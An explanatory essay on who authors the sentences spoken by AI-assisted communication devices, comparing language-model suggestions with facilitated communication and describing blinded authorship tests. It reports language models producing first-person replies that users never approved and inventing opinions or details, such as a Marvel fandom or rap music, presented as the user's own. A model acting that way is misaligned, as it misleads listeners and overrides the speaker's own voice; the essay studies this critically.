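# Labelling AI-Generated Words in Assistive Communication Devices

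## How an assistive device produces a sentence, and whose words it speaks

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices that people use when they cannot rely on speech alone. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a reference page for clinicians from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists manual signs, gestures, letter boards, picture boards and electronic speech-generating devices. A speech-generating device speaks aloud what its user types, selects or approves, and is now often an app on an ordinary tablet or phone.

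For decades, people composed nearly every sentence that assistive communication devices spoke. Usually the user did this, but sometimes a parent or therapist had saved the sentence in advance. Devices can now contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes sentences by predicting likely next words. Such a device can offer its user a finished reply, then say it in a synthetic copy of the user's own voice. Whether anyone owes the listener, the user or the buyer notice of this depends on how the sentence was produced, which can happen in more ways than the phrase "AI-generated" suggests.

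Some users have cerebral palsy, autism or an intellectual disability, and may still be learning language through the device. Others lost their speech as adults, after a stroke or through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, and remember how they used to talk. More than 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide cannot rely on speech alone, according to RERC on AAC's *Priorities for Future AAC Research and Development* (2024), a white paper from a federally funded US research centre. These figures are rough, because they come from a 2020 textbook and ASHA gives the same ones for people who "may benefit" from AAC. More than 2 million people in the United States have a device, according to ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026), a news release for teachers.

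### The speed gap

Most of the interest in AI comes from how slow the devices are. Waller (2018), in *Telling tales*, puts ordinary speech at 125 to 185 words a minute. People who select letters directly, with a finger or their eyes, manage 8 to 10, and people who work a single switch manage about 2. Abbreviations and word prediction raise the rate to 12 to 18. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026), in *I, Robot?*, give this range for AAC users in general, though it describes people whose software is already helping them. Individuals differ a lot. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author and a full-time AAC user with only minor motor disabilities, averaged 31 words a minute on a phone keyboard without AI suggestions.

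Suppose Ruth, who has ALS, types with her eyes. Her friend Dan asks, "Are you coming on Friday?" Her carer collects her early, so she wants to say, "Yes, but I have to leave at nine." A speaker says those eight words in about three seconds. Typing with her eyes, Ruth needs most of a minute, or roughly half a minute with good word prediction. With a single switch, she would need four minutes. Waller notes that a pause of more than three seconds is already awkward.

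People adapt by saying less, or they lose their turn. In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices in meetings. One described hosts who end the meeting while he or she is still typing. A better keyboard will not fix this, because even good typists without disabilities compose at only about 27 words a minute, Waller reports, while experimental systems built on whole stored sentences have reached 64. Approaching the speed of talk seems to require whole sentences that the user does not spell out, so something other than the user's typing has to supply the wording at that moment.

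### From a thought to a spoken sentence

Ruth can spell out her answer. She looks at each letter on an on-screen keyboard until the device selects it, reads the line over and selects "speak", and a speech synthesiser turns the text into sound. A person without reliable control of hands or eyes may use scanning instead. The device highlights one row of letters after another until the person presses a switch to choose a row, then steps through the letters in that row until a second press chooses one. Spelling is the slowest method but the most flexible, because it works for surnames, passwords, private jokes and everything else that no program would predict.

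A stored phrase is a sentence saved in the device beforehand. Before her speech failed, Ruth recorded a few dozen in her own voice, a practice ASHA calls message banking. She can play one of them, "Count me in!", with a single selection, but it doesn't mention nine o'clock. Many AAC users put work into their stored phrases. Beneteau and colleagues interviewed one person who advises building a library and checking how each phrase sounds, and another who keeps a button with a prepared phrase for when a committee is about to vote.

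Other users never wrote the phrases they speak. Up to 90 per cent of people born with a communication disability struggle to acquire functional literacy, and Waller observes that other people, usually adults around them, supplied the words and phrases behind their symbols. Devices were therefore speaking first-person sentences written by somebody else well before language models arrived.

Word prediction offers likely completions of the word in progress and likely next words, based on what the user has typed so far. Older systems counted how often short runs of words occur together. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in AAC design, reports that large language models make better predictions. Ruth types "Yes, but I have to leave" and the device offers "early". She accepts it because "at nine" would take several more selections, so Dan never learns the time.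 People have long worried about such small changes to what a user meant to say. In the 1990s, therapists and teachers told Waller's group at Dundee that word prediction was "putting words into the mouths of children".

As predictions get longer, the device comes closer to writing the sentence for the user. In the app that Weinberg and colleagues built, a model trained on seven months of Weinberg's messages shows a continuation in grey after the cursor, and he taps the last word he wants to keep. The model's instructions include the line "Do not introduce new ideas or unfamiliar phrasing," an attempt to have it finish a person's sentence without deciding what the sentence says.

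In retrieval, the device automatically searches stored phrases, past conversations or personal notes for text that fits the moment. Dan's question contains the word "Friday", so the device searches Ruth's history and brings up a message that she wrote entirely by herself in March: "Yes, I'm coming, save me a seat."

With keyword expansion, Ruth types a few words and a language model builds the sentence. The project page *Empowering AAC users using AI* puts this first among the uses of language models in AAC. Ruth enters "yes leave 9" and gets back "Yes, I'm leaving at nine." The sentence is grammatical, but Dan will probably take it to mean that she is leaving home at nine, when she meant that she would be on her way back by then. Three keywords can fit several sentences, and only Ruth knows which one she meant.

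The last route needs no input from her. The device picks up Dan's speech, transcribes it and drafts a reply. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, simulated this by giving ChatGPT only the partner's side of a chat. When the partner mentioned going out on Friday, the model replied that the plans sounded exciting and asked what was on the agenda. Although a casual listener might think this a pleasant conversation, Griffiths and colleagues stress that no user had any part in it, so the replies expressed nobody's opinions.

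Researchers have been sketching systems of this kind since at least 2012, and the RERC on AAC white paper lists devices that draw on data from partners and surroundings as a development priority. Besides overheard speech, Frisch and colleagues list cameras, suggestions the partner types and software that identifies who is speaking as possible sources. They leave open whether AAC users or the people near them would want such monitoring.

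### How retrieval and a language model work together

Left to itself, a general language model knows nothing about Ruth. Retrieval on its own can return only what someone has already written. Designers therefore join the two: the search finds personal text, and the model rewrites it to fit the conversation. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SocializeChat*, describe such a system in enough detail to follow it step by step. They built it on ChatGPT-4 for older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments. Dan's question would pass through it like this:

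1. Speech recognition transcribes "Are you coming on Friday?"
2. A language-processing tool extracts the keywords, say "coming" and "Friday".
3. For each keyword the program looks up 40 words of related meaning. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. All these related words form one set, A.
4. Every personal record r receives a score equal to the number of words in A that also occur in the record: score(r) = |A ∩ r|. The three records with the highest scores go forward.
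5. The program assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, the task (here, answering rather than opening a conversation), the three records, a profile of Dan, rules about closeness and the earlier chats with Dan.
6. The model returns several generated suggestions. Ruth picks one, asks for a change or types something else, and a synthesiser speaks the result.

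Ruth herself sets a level of closeness for each conversation partner, which determines how much of the record appears in the model's replies. The model must be polite and leave out personal details with a distant acquaintance, but it should use those details and ask questions back with someone very familiar.

Two features of this design matter for honesty, and the listener can see neither. One is the scoring, which counts overlapping words and, as Xiang and colleagues describe it, takes no account of a record's date or whether the record is a yes or a no. "I love our Fridays at the club" and "I can't face Fridays at the club any more" would score about the same. The model receives the full text of only three records. It may well account for the "can't" if that record is among them, but an out-of-date record can take the place of the one that matters.

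The other is the direction of the suggestions. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a partner asks whether the user would like to go and see a park. All four suggested replies begin with "Sure", though they differ in how much they reveal about fishing and stargazing. Xiang and colleagues note this initial tendency towards positive replies. A user who wants to refuse can select a "Disagree" tag and have the model try again, or can type, but both take extra effort. Ruth would similarly get four ways of saying yes to Dan, varying in warmth, and none would mention nine o'clock.

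Someone other than the user may also write the personal records that the device draws on. In the user study of SocializeChat, the research team helped participants fill in their records, and in daily life a relative or carer may do all of it. Griffiths and colleagues gave ChatGPT a made-up profile which said, among other things, that the speaker liked Marvel comics. ChatGPT turned this into "I'm a huge fan of Marvel Comics." If a carer had only guessed that the user liked the comics, the device would exaggerate that guess and present it as the user's own view.

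### The four contributions

Griffiths and colleagues end their paper by asking who creates the intent and who generates the content. A device that speaks requires two more questions, and all four together cover the four contributions to any utterance.

- The idea is what the utterance communicates: that Ruth is coming, and that she must leave at nine.
- The wording is the particular sentence that carries the idea.
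- The sound is the voice in which the listener hears it. It may be a stock synthetic voice, a recording or a voice clone, which AI makes from recordings of a particular person.
- Approval is the user's deliberate act of releasing a particular message after a chance to check it.

Each of these may come from the user or from something else, and a single sentence can easily mix the two. Waller describes a Dundee project, "How was School Today?", that generated simple sentences about a child's day from location tags and timetables. After "A visitor was there," the child could press a smiley face and the device would add "She was nice," putting the child's opinion into the software's words. Users may sometimes feel closer to machine wording than to words another person has stored for them. Children who used another Dundee program to tell computer-made puns seemed to know that no adult had stored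 the jokes for them, and there was some evidence that this made them keener to tell them.

The machine can also give the user ideas. Despite the instruction not to add any, it once suggested an ending that Weinberg had not at first intended, and he accepted it because it was accurate and useful. Most people would say the idea was his, since he read it, recognised it as true and chose to say it, but they would have a slight reservation because it came from the machine. That reservation is the reason for treating the source of an idea separately from the user's approval of it.

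Users can also approve a message to different degrees, so a button press alone does not show how fully they endorse it. Weinberg and colleagues note that accepting a suggestion can be quick while rejecting or editing it takes disproportionate effort, especially for people with limited movement. Frisch and colleagues expect tired users to accept longer predictions more often. A user may settle for a suggestion that is close enough when the alternative is another minute of eye typing. In the extreme case, a user presses the button without understanding the message. Griffiths and colleagues see an important ethical difference between choosing a message with and without understanding it.

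Authorship, meaning the user's standing as the source of a message, depends on the user's part in the idea, the wording and the approval, not on the voice that speaks it. A message that Ruth types letter by letter is hers even if a stock voice reads it out. If a model writes a reply that she never sees, speaking it in a perfect clone of her voice does not make it hers.

Here are Dan's question and the answers that each route produced.

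| Route | What Dan hears | Idea | Wording | Sound | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-by-letter typing | "Yes, but I have to leave at nine." | Ruth | Ruth | Synthesiser | Ruth |
| Stored phrase | "Count me in!" | Ruth, without the time | Ruth, years ago | Ruth's recording | Ruth |
| Word prediction | "Yes, but I have to leave early." | Ruth, less exact | Ruth, last word from the model | Synthesiser | Ruth |
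| Retrieval | "Yes, I'm coming, save me a seat." | Ruth in March; today only in part | Ruth, in March | Synthesiser | Ruth |
| Keyword expansion | "Yes, I'm leaving at nine." | Ruth, distorted | Model, from three keywords | Synthesiser | Ruth, perhaps in haste |
| Retrieval plus language model | "Sure, I love our Fridays at the club." | Model, from an old note | Model | Synthesiser | Ruth, from a list of yeses |
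| Reply to overheard speech, spoken automatically | "Sounds exciting! What's the plan?" | Model | Model | Synthesiser | Nobody |

Every word in the retrieval row is Ruth's, so a check of the wording alone would pass it as fully authentic. But she wrote it about a different Friday, when she could stay all evening and wanted a seat. If she selects it now because it is quick, Dan will save her a seat and expect her to stay. An older message can fit even less well, because she may have fallen out with the club since, or written it to someone with whom she was on quite different terms. Weinberg and colleagues report a related problem with a model trained on personal history, which suggested true details about his family and religion when he did not want to raise them. A sentence the user wrote may therefore not be what the user means now. Keyword expansion, by contrast, could have produced "Yes,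 though I'll need to be off by nine", which Ruth did not write but which is exactly what she meant.

People often have help when they speak. Many AAC users, for example, tell stories by giving a keyword to a partner who knows them well. The partner fills in the rest, and the user confirms or corrects it. Griffiths and colleagues value this joint construction highly, and they consider it honest because the participants share an understanding of where the meaning came from. Dan hears a fluent sentence from a loudspeaker and doesn't know where its meaning came from unless somebody or something informs him.

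### Audiences and labels

Ruth is the first person who might need to know where a suggestion came from. It could be one of her old messages, newly generated text or a mixture, and these may all look alike on the screen. She can judge a suggestion better if she knows which it is, who wrote the notes it draws on, and that the list tends to favour yes answers.

Dan may credit Ruth with warmth that a model wrote, or he may deny her credit for a sentence that she spelled out letter by letter. AAC users have faced the second mistake for years. After one interviewee in the study by Beneteau and colleagues had given major speeches, people asked him how the "so called machine" knew what to say. A friend of Weinberg's said of the new app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features may give partners the false impression that the software, not the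 user, controls the message.

The buyer or funder is often someone other than Ruth or Dan, such as an insurer, a school or a health service, and may decide based on a demonstration or a clinician's report. ASHA counts writing such reports among the duties of speech-language pathologists. The typical fault in these cases is overselling, or claiming that more of the output comes from the user than the evidence shows. Speed figures encourage this because, as Frisch and colleagues point out, a high rate of text entry can mask a user's loss of authentic voice or autonomy. A funder who sees only words per minute cannot tell how much of the speed comes from the user and how much from the model.

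A label can be a disclosure or a machine-readable mark. Disclosure tells a person, in a way they can notice, that AI produced the words or the sound. It might be a tag beside a suggestion on Ruth's screen, a remark to Dan or a paragraph in a brochure. Some AAC users already do something similar without AI. One interviewee, for example, opens each meeting with a stored explanation of how she communicates. A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file or audio stream that software can detect and that people may not notice. Beneteau and colleagues, who studied AI stand-ins that attend meetings for people, recommend that designers consider both watermarks and a short explanation for listeners, so that nobody confuses AI-written speech with human words in a synthetic voice.

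If the synthesiser marks its audio as artificial, the mark appears on all seven answers in the table except the one Ruth recorded, including the one she spelled out in full. Software that reads the mark could correctly identify the sound as artificial, but not determine where the words came from. Kadeem, another of the nine interviewees, expects AAC users to suffer from public fear and from laws that aim to detect AI. Bank staff had already hung up on him because they took him for a machine, although none of the nine was using AI to compose speech.

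## Facilitated communication: a technique presented as the disabled person's own words

The bank staff who hung up on Kadeem doubted words that were his own. With facilitated communication (FC), families, teachers and therapists made the opposite mistake by crediting disabled people with words that someone else was producing. FC involved no AI, but the dispute over it gave researchers a way to test whose words a person is typing. Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models could repeat the mistake.

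### What people saw and why they believed it

In facilitated communication (FC), a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or elbow of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters on a keyboard or printed board. The facilitator is supposed to steady the movement without choosing the letters. Proponents held that many people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities could read and write far better than anyone had guessed, but had trouble starting and stopping movements and finding words on demand. They believed that steadying the person's hand or arm could help them express what they already knew.

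The results looked convincing. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, studied 11 Finnish schoolchildren who had used FC for one to three years. School officials had originally classed all of them as severely disabled, but because of the typing, staff now considered six of them intellectually normal or superior. When a researcher asked one boy why he did not facilitate with everybody, the typed answer was that not everyone can do it, and "I want to be sure that I will be understood right." A hospital psychologist, an autism association and a university clinic all supported the schools' use of the technique.

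The facilitators were sincere. Researchers attribute the typing to ideomotor responses, small movements that people make without noticing, as they do at séances. A facilitator who is steering believes that she is following, so her sincerity is not evidence of whose words they are. Parents also had strong reasons to believe. The historian Amy Lutz, whose son speaks very little, told the New York Times that the belief that a child is secretly brilliant can justify a lifetime of round-the-clock care, in a report reprinted by the Oman Observer as *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026).

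Supporters also cited the texts' odd spellings and unusual phrases as signs of a distinctive author. The review *Does Linguistic Analysis Confirm the Validity of Facilitated Communication?* found this reasoning circular and concluded that the oddities were better explained as by-products of an unusual way of writing. Style is even weaker evidence with a language model, because a model trained on someone's old messages will reproduce that person's habits even when they had no part in the new sentence.

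### How a blinded test finds the author

Suppose a tester shows a boy a picture of a cup and his facilitator a picture of a train, and neither sees the other's picture. The tester puts both pictures away and asks the boy to type what he saw, with the facilitator supporting his hand as usual. If the pair types "cup", the word came from the boy. If they type "train", it came from the facilitator.

A wrong answer alone proves little, because the boy might be tired, nervous or unable to find the word. So the tester also runs trials in which the boy and the facilitator see the same picture. If they succeed on those but fail whenever the facilitator doesn't know the answer, tiredness and nerves are poor explanations, because they should affect both kinds of trial. Trials without the facilitator's hand show what the boy can do by himself.

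Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) ran such a test at a residential autism programme in New York State, with its 12 most competent FC users and nine facilitators. In some trials only the participant saw a picture, in others the participant typed without physical help, and in the rest both saw pictures, sometimes the same and sometimes different. When the pictures differed, the only labels that matched either picture named the one the facilitator had seen.

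*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of facilitated communication (FC), describes a test that staff expected would prove the critics wrong. Facilitators told participants beforehand that the purpose was "to show others that facilitated communication is real." They chose everyday objects, let participants get used to the room and gave them breaks. By the post's count, participants gave no clearly correct response to the picture they were shown in 180 trials, and the facilitators were devastated.

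Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of facilitated practice, keeping the questions and pictures hidden from the facilitators. None of the participants showed unexpected literacy in either test, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the practice sessions.

Defenders objected that researchers picked unsuitable cases and tested them under artificial conditions. Saloviita and colleagues therefore included every regular FC user they could find in the schools of one Finnish city. A speech therapist the children knew ran the sessions, mostly in her usual therapy room. She held papers out of the facilitators' view or asked the facilitators to close their eyes, instead of putting up screens. She also accepted misspellings and near-synonyms.

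When the facilitators knew the answer, the pairs typed it correctly in 81 of 100 attempts. When the facilitators did not know it, the pairs gave 3 correct or partly correct answers out of 190. One of those three is doubtful, because the pair that typed "pocket knife" for a pocket knife had just typed the same word for a ball. Difficult vocabulary cannot explain the gap, because the pairs scored 2 per cent on familiar objects that only the child could see and 83 per cent on largely the same objects when the facilitator could see them too.

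In one task, the child saw a rabbit asleep in a cage while the facilitator saw only the cue word "sleeps". One pair typed that a girl was sleeping in bed and that it was night. No pair mentioned a rabbit. Someone had built a fluent, plausible but false scene from the facilitator's single word, much as a language model does from a prompt with little detail. Later, the therapist secretly turned the keyboard face down while the facilitators had their eyes closed. Two children turned it back over, but the others went on "typing" on the blank side.

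FC also hid abilities that some children had. One girl could type with all ten fingers and, when shown a picture, wrote without help that a teddy was eating honey. With a facilitator's hand on hers, she typed nonsense for the same picture. A boy who could write his name with a pen got none of its letters right when his facilitator could not see the keyboard. The tests show that the facilitated sentences were not a record of the children's thoughts. They are not evidence that the children had no thoughts, or that they could not spell some of them out.

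*Facilitated communication and authorship* (Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the experiments for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) searched the later literature and found no new experiments on authorship. It found only three interview studies, which assumed the disabled person was the author, and 15 commentaries, 14 of them critical.

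### Harms and official warnings

In 1992, a facilitator helped Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, type messages accusing her father and brother of sexual abuse. Lawyers in the case asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist in Boston, to test the method. He showed the girl and her facilitator pictures that only sometimes matched. Every object they identified correctly was one the facilitator had seen.

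ASHA's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, lists false allegations of abuse, the best-known harm, along with lost time and money, false hope for families and delayed access to methods that work. People can also lose their own say, which is harder to measure. Four of the 11 Finnish children sometimes appeared to resist facilitation, by force or by spitting and kicking, yet the adults kept using it as the children's means of expression. They treated the typing as the children's view despite these signs of refusal.

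ASHA says that nobody should use FC or treat its output as the disabled person's communication. Its warning does not cover independent typing, without a facilitator's influence. At least 19 organisations had warned against FC by 2018, according to Hemsley and colleagues. *Facilitated communication and rapid prompting method* (2019), from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), lists statements by psychiatrists going back to 1993, by paediatricians from 1998 and by psychologists from 2003. Griffiths and colleagues add NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, to the organisations that have warned against FC.

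### Letterboards and the defenders' case

In newer methods such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper does not touch the person, but holds a letterboard in front of them and gives prompts while they point. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* treats these methods as closely related to FC because they too depend on a facilitator. The helper can still influence what the person spells. Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created the Rapid Prompting Method, acknowledges that parents often guide the output, and the New York Times reporter watched her tap under the board and lean towards a letter. She says about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have gone on to write or type by themselves, as her son Tito did.

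The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objects that ASHA failed to engage properly with nonspeaking people and presumes that every message from a user of these methods is someone else's. ASAN wants professionals to assess each person individually, and it fears that a blanket rule will take language away from people who have no comparable alternative. This is a serious concern, but individual assessment needs some way to tell whether the words are the user's own. A blinded test is one way, but practitioners of the newer methods have mostly declined it as stressful and demeaning.

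Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) offered different evidence in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*. They also distrusted blinded tests because nonspeaking children lack the years of practice that speaking children get in telling adults things the adults don't know. Their nine participants, all experienced letterboard users, wore eye-tracking glasses while an assistant read them an article and asked 24 questions. The participants pointed to roughly one letter a second, and on average 94 per cent of the letters were correct for the word. They looked at 71 per cent of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead, although individual figures ranged from 32 to 99 per cent.

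Jaswal and colleagues reason that an assistant cueing each letter would have to signal one of 26 letters every second, and the participant would have to spot and decode each signal almost without error. The participants also slowed down at the start of a new word and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

This is decent evidence that the participants could spell and were not just poking at whatever letter the assistant put under their finger. It is weaker evidence that the answers were their own. The assistant had read the article aloud and knew the answers to the factual questions, and nobody could check the answers to the open-ended ones, such as what the participant had had to wait for. Fluent spelling might look much the same whether the speller chose the word or the assistant prompted it.

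Katharine Beals, an autism specialist who wrote the critique *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication* (2021), asks why a blinded test should cause more anxiety than wearing strange headgear. The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research* also quotes her as arguing that eight of the nine participants could speak short phrases and so should have been able to say their sophisticated answers aloud. This argument is less persuasive, because some people have a motor disorder that affects speech much more than pointing.

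The dispute was still going in 2026. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* describes a forthcoming review that found 5,856 publications mentioning the newer methods, none with an adequate test of authorship. Jaswal objects that the reviewers' criteria exclude eye-tracking. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, called for more research, though not for more blinded tests. Critics answered with a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and Jaswal's group replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026). Such typers do exist, and what they type alone is theirs, but this does not settle who wrote the sentences that they or anyone else produced through a helper. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is now running blinded tests.

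### A language model in the facilitator's place

Griffiths and colleagues use casuistry, an ethical method that compares a new case with a similar one on which people have already reached a judgement. They compare facilitated communication, the settled case, with a communication device whose language model takes its prompts from the device itself or from someone other than the user.

Their two ChatGPT simulations were of this kind. In one, the program had only the partner's half of the chat, and it replied that rain "can be cozy" and that a pub crawl with a quiz sounded like a perfect mix. In the other, the made-up profile of the Marvel fan also included that she lived in Mansfield and liked McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time the experimenter typed "next", the program produced another line of small talk. It called Mansfield "a pretty cool place to live" and wrote that City had "been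 on fire lately". The profile contained neither opinion, so the lines would not have been her own even if the profile had been accurate.

The exchanges are enough to make the comparison with facilitated communication (FC) reasonable. But they were not tests of a product, and they don't show how often real devices work this way. Griffiths and colleagues also say that not every device with a language model would become what they call "techno-FC".

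AI-generated messages most closely resemble facilitated communication when the user contributes nothing, or contributes only through a profile that others wrote. The listener then hears a fluent first-person sentence and credits the user with an idea that came from elsewhere, as the teachers did in Finland. The resemblance is still close if the user presses a button without understanding the message, because the press then shows no more approval than the movement of a guided finger.

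Ruth, the eye-typing user with ALS, can read each suggestion, reject it and spell out something else without anyone touching her. Her friends already know that she has opinions and can express them, since she did so for decades. If she sees that Dan will misunderstand the suggestion "Yes, I'm leaving at nine" and changes it, she is the author in a way that no facilitated typist in the blinded trials was. If she lets a poor suggestion through, she can correct it in her next message.

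A device also differs from a facilitator because its software can log which words the user entered, which the model wrote and which notes the model drew on. Facilitators did not know what they were contributing, and it took an experiment to find out. If a device keeps no such log, its maker either decided against one or didn't think of it.

### When two people make the meaning

Strictly requiring every word to come from the user would rule out much honest communication. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist helping a child tell the story of a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt, and the child selects "nervous" on the device. When she asks who the story is about and points to a figure in the picture, the child answers "me" and "Mom". She writes it all down on a large sheet of paper, and the result is a story that neither of them could have told this way alone.

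Jaswal and colleagues defend letterboards with a similar point, that speaking people also finish one another's sentences and that influence is everywhere in conversation. That is true, but the therapist's questions are audible, and the child picks her own answers and can pick different ones. In facilitated communication, the facilitator's and the disabled person's contributions came out through one moving finger, so nobody could separate them, and the disabled person had no reliable way to object.

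A language model could also hide the therapist's kind of help. Given "nervous", "me" and "Mom" from a child, it might produce "I was nervous, but Mom made me feel better." Her mother may have done so, but the child's three words don't establish it. Griffiths and colleagues worry that an adult-sounding sentence takes away the child's chance to work out what she thinks, since a child still learning language may not have a finished opinion for the device to express. The software may misattribute words to her and also settle the question before she has considered it.

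Pease and Griffiths (2026), in *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, place devices on a spectrum of authorship and agency instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest. They ask how much control a user can hand to a model while remaining the author, and they expect the answer to vary with the person and the occasion. That seems right for someone who knowingly lets the device order a coffee. It does not help when the user is unaware that the device may, in their words, "talk for" them, because users cannot choose to hand over control without knowing they are doing so.

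### An equivalent test for an AI device

A tester can adapt the blinded test by giving the user and the device different information. The tester shows Ruth a photograph of a boat while the device's microphone and camera are off. With her consent, the tester has also put a false note in her records saying the photograph showed a train. Dan, who has seen neither the photograph nor the note, asks her what the picture was of.

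| What Ruth has seen | What the device has | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | A note about a boat | Whether she and the device can manage the task at all |
| Boat | No information about the picture | Whether she can get her own knowledge through the device |
| Boat | A false note about a train | Whether she catches and corrects the device's mistake |
| Boat | AI features switched off | What she can say, and how fast, without the model |
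| Ruth is absent | Dan's question and the note | What the device would have said without her |

The row without Ruth is a control, like running a brain-signal decoder on noise. If the device produces much the same reply whether or not she is there, she is very unlikely to be the source of that reply.

Scoring has to be stricter than it was for FC. If Ruth enters "boat" and the device says, "It was a lovely old boat, just like my father's", the test word is right, but the model has added the admiration and the comparison to her father's boat. A tester would need to check every claim in the sentence and ask her about it afterwards without using the model. Because people approve sentences less carefully when they are tired or rushed, some trials should take place late in the day, with Dan waiting for her reply.

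The objection about practice applies here too. A user who has rarely had to tell people something they didn't know may fail for that reason, and the failure would be evidence about that way of using the device, not about the person's mind. Feelings and opinions are also harder to test than the name of an object. But a user who reliably communicates "boat" despite a false cue of "train" has shown that they can get their own message through the device, which a fluent demonstration cannot show.

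Stephen Camarata, a speech and hearing scientist at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a standard protocol for checking authorship when people who use assisted or augmented communication represent the autistic community at scientific meetings. According to The Transmitter, speakers would disclose the protocol much as researchers disclose conflicts of interest. For an AI device, a useful disclosure would name the features switched on during the test, since a result obtained with letter-by-letter typing is little evidence of who wrote replies drafted from overheard speech.

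## Research systems that suggest sentences to AAC users

Researchers who build sentence-suggesting devices have seldom asked whether the resulting messages are the user's own. Until recently, they mostly measured how much typing a device could save, sometimes without including any AAC users. Later studies tested live suggestions with users, and one user spent three months with a language model trained on his own messages. These studies give some idea of how often people accept machine-written sentences and what they are accepting.

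### Savings measured on simulated users

Stored sentences are quick to speak but hard to find. Early research systems such as TALK held about 500 of them, sorted by topic, and the user had to remember where each one was. *A Design Engineering Approach for Quantitatively Exploring Context-Aware Sentence Retrieval* (Kristensson, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) proposes a keyboard that searches for them automatically. The keyboard treats every sentence the user has spoken as a small document containing its words and tags for the place, the time or the conversation partner. After each keystroke, it searches them for the words typed so far and the current tags, then shows the sentences that match best. If Ruth types "Yes" while talking to Dan, sentences she once said to Dan move up the list.

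Researchers usually evaluate these systems by keystroke savings, 1 − k/n, where k is the number of keystrokes the user makes and n is the number needed to type the full sentence. For example, "Yes, I'm coming, save me a seat." takes 32 keystrokes to type. If the system suggests it after the user types "Yes", and the user selects it with one more keystroke, the total is four keystrokes, a saving of 87.5 per cent.

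Kristensson and colleagues simulated a hypothetical user with 500 stored sentences and found keystroke savings of 50 to 96 per cent. The savings depended on how accurate the word prediction and tags were, and on how often the user repeated an old sentence. No AAC user took part, for fairly good reasons. A real user might need six months with the device before it held enough sentences to be useful, and it may be wrong to ask someone to give up a familiar device for that long.

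The headline of the University of Cambridge's press release on this work, *AI reduces 'communication gap' for nonverbal people by as much as half*, is about people, although the study had no participants. Keystrokes are also a poor measure of the gap. Suppose halving the keystrokes doubled Ruth's speed from 10 to 20 words a minute, with no time lost reading the suggestions. If Dan talks at 150 words a minute, the gap between them would shrink from 140 to 130.

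In *KWickChat*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) argued that retrieval works well only when the right sentence is already stored. Their system writes new sentences instead. The user enters a few keywords, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, expands them into several candidate replies, using the conversation so far and a "persona", a list of short facts about the user. The researchers used a second program to extract keywords from 11,000 sample dialogues, then trained GPT-2 to write replies from those keywords.

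They reported a keystroke saving of about 71 per cent, but this depends on which sentences count as good enough. The simulation measured this by word error rate, which is the number of words that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to turn the generated sentence into the intended one, divided by the length of the intended one. The 71 per cent figure used a threshold of 0.65. Ruth wanted to say "Yes, but I have to leave at nine" and got "Yes, I'm leaving at nine." Correcting that takes two substitutions and three insertions against eight intended words, a rate of 0.625, so her misleading sentence would count as good enough.

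Shen and colleagues also had two people rate how close 400 generated sentences were in meaning to the intended ones. Both gave the best candidate in each exchange a median score of 4 out of 5. This result is more reassuring, but a user in conversation has to pick out the best candidate herself while somebody waits.

In one example printed by Shen and colleagues, the persona listed rap music and a pet called Charlie. From the keywords "philip charlie listening music", the model produced several candidates, including "i am listening to rap music right now with my pet charlie". The keywords didn't mention rap or say what the speaker was doing at that moment. Another persona stated that the user likes to shoot a bow, but from "remodel bow hunting" the model wrote two candidates in which the speaker does not have a bow. Current models are far better than GPT-2 and would probably avoid the mistake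 with the bow. They might still add details like the rap music, because the system is designed to fill gaps from the user's profile. Shen and colleagues made no claims about the suitability of the replies.

### Live suggestions, and jokes on time

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) showed live suggestions to 12 AAC users in their study *The less I type, the better*. In three tasks, the users extended a short reply, answered questions about themselves from a paragraph of background, and turned a few words into a request for help. The model offered four sentences each time. When the partner asked "Hey, how is it going?" and the user typed "OK", the choices included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks".

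Participants thought suggestions like these could save them time and effort. Most found them very useful, particularly the requests, although sometimes none of the four fit what they wanted to say. They also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style.

The tasks differ in how much it matters to the listener who composed the sentence. If a request gets the window shut, it hardly matters who worded it. "I'm doing well, thanks" is warmer than "OK", and a user who picks it to be polite is doing what speaking people do all day. But if a nurse is asking, the warmer answer could hide something she needs to know, and she would do better to ask again than to read much into the phrasing.

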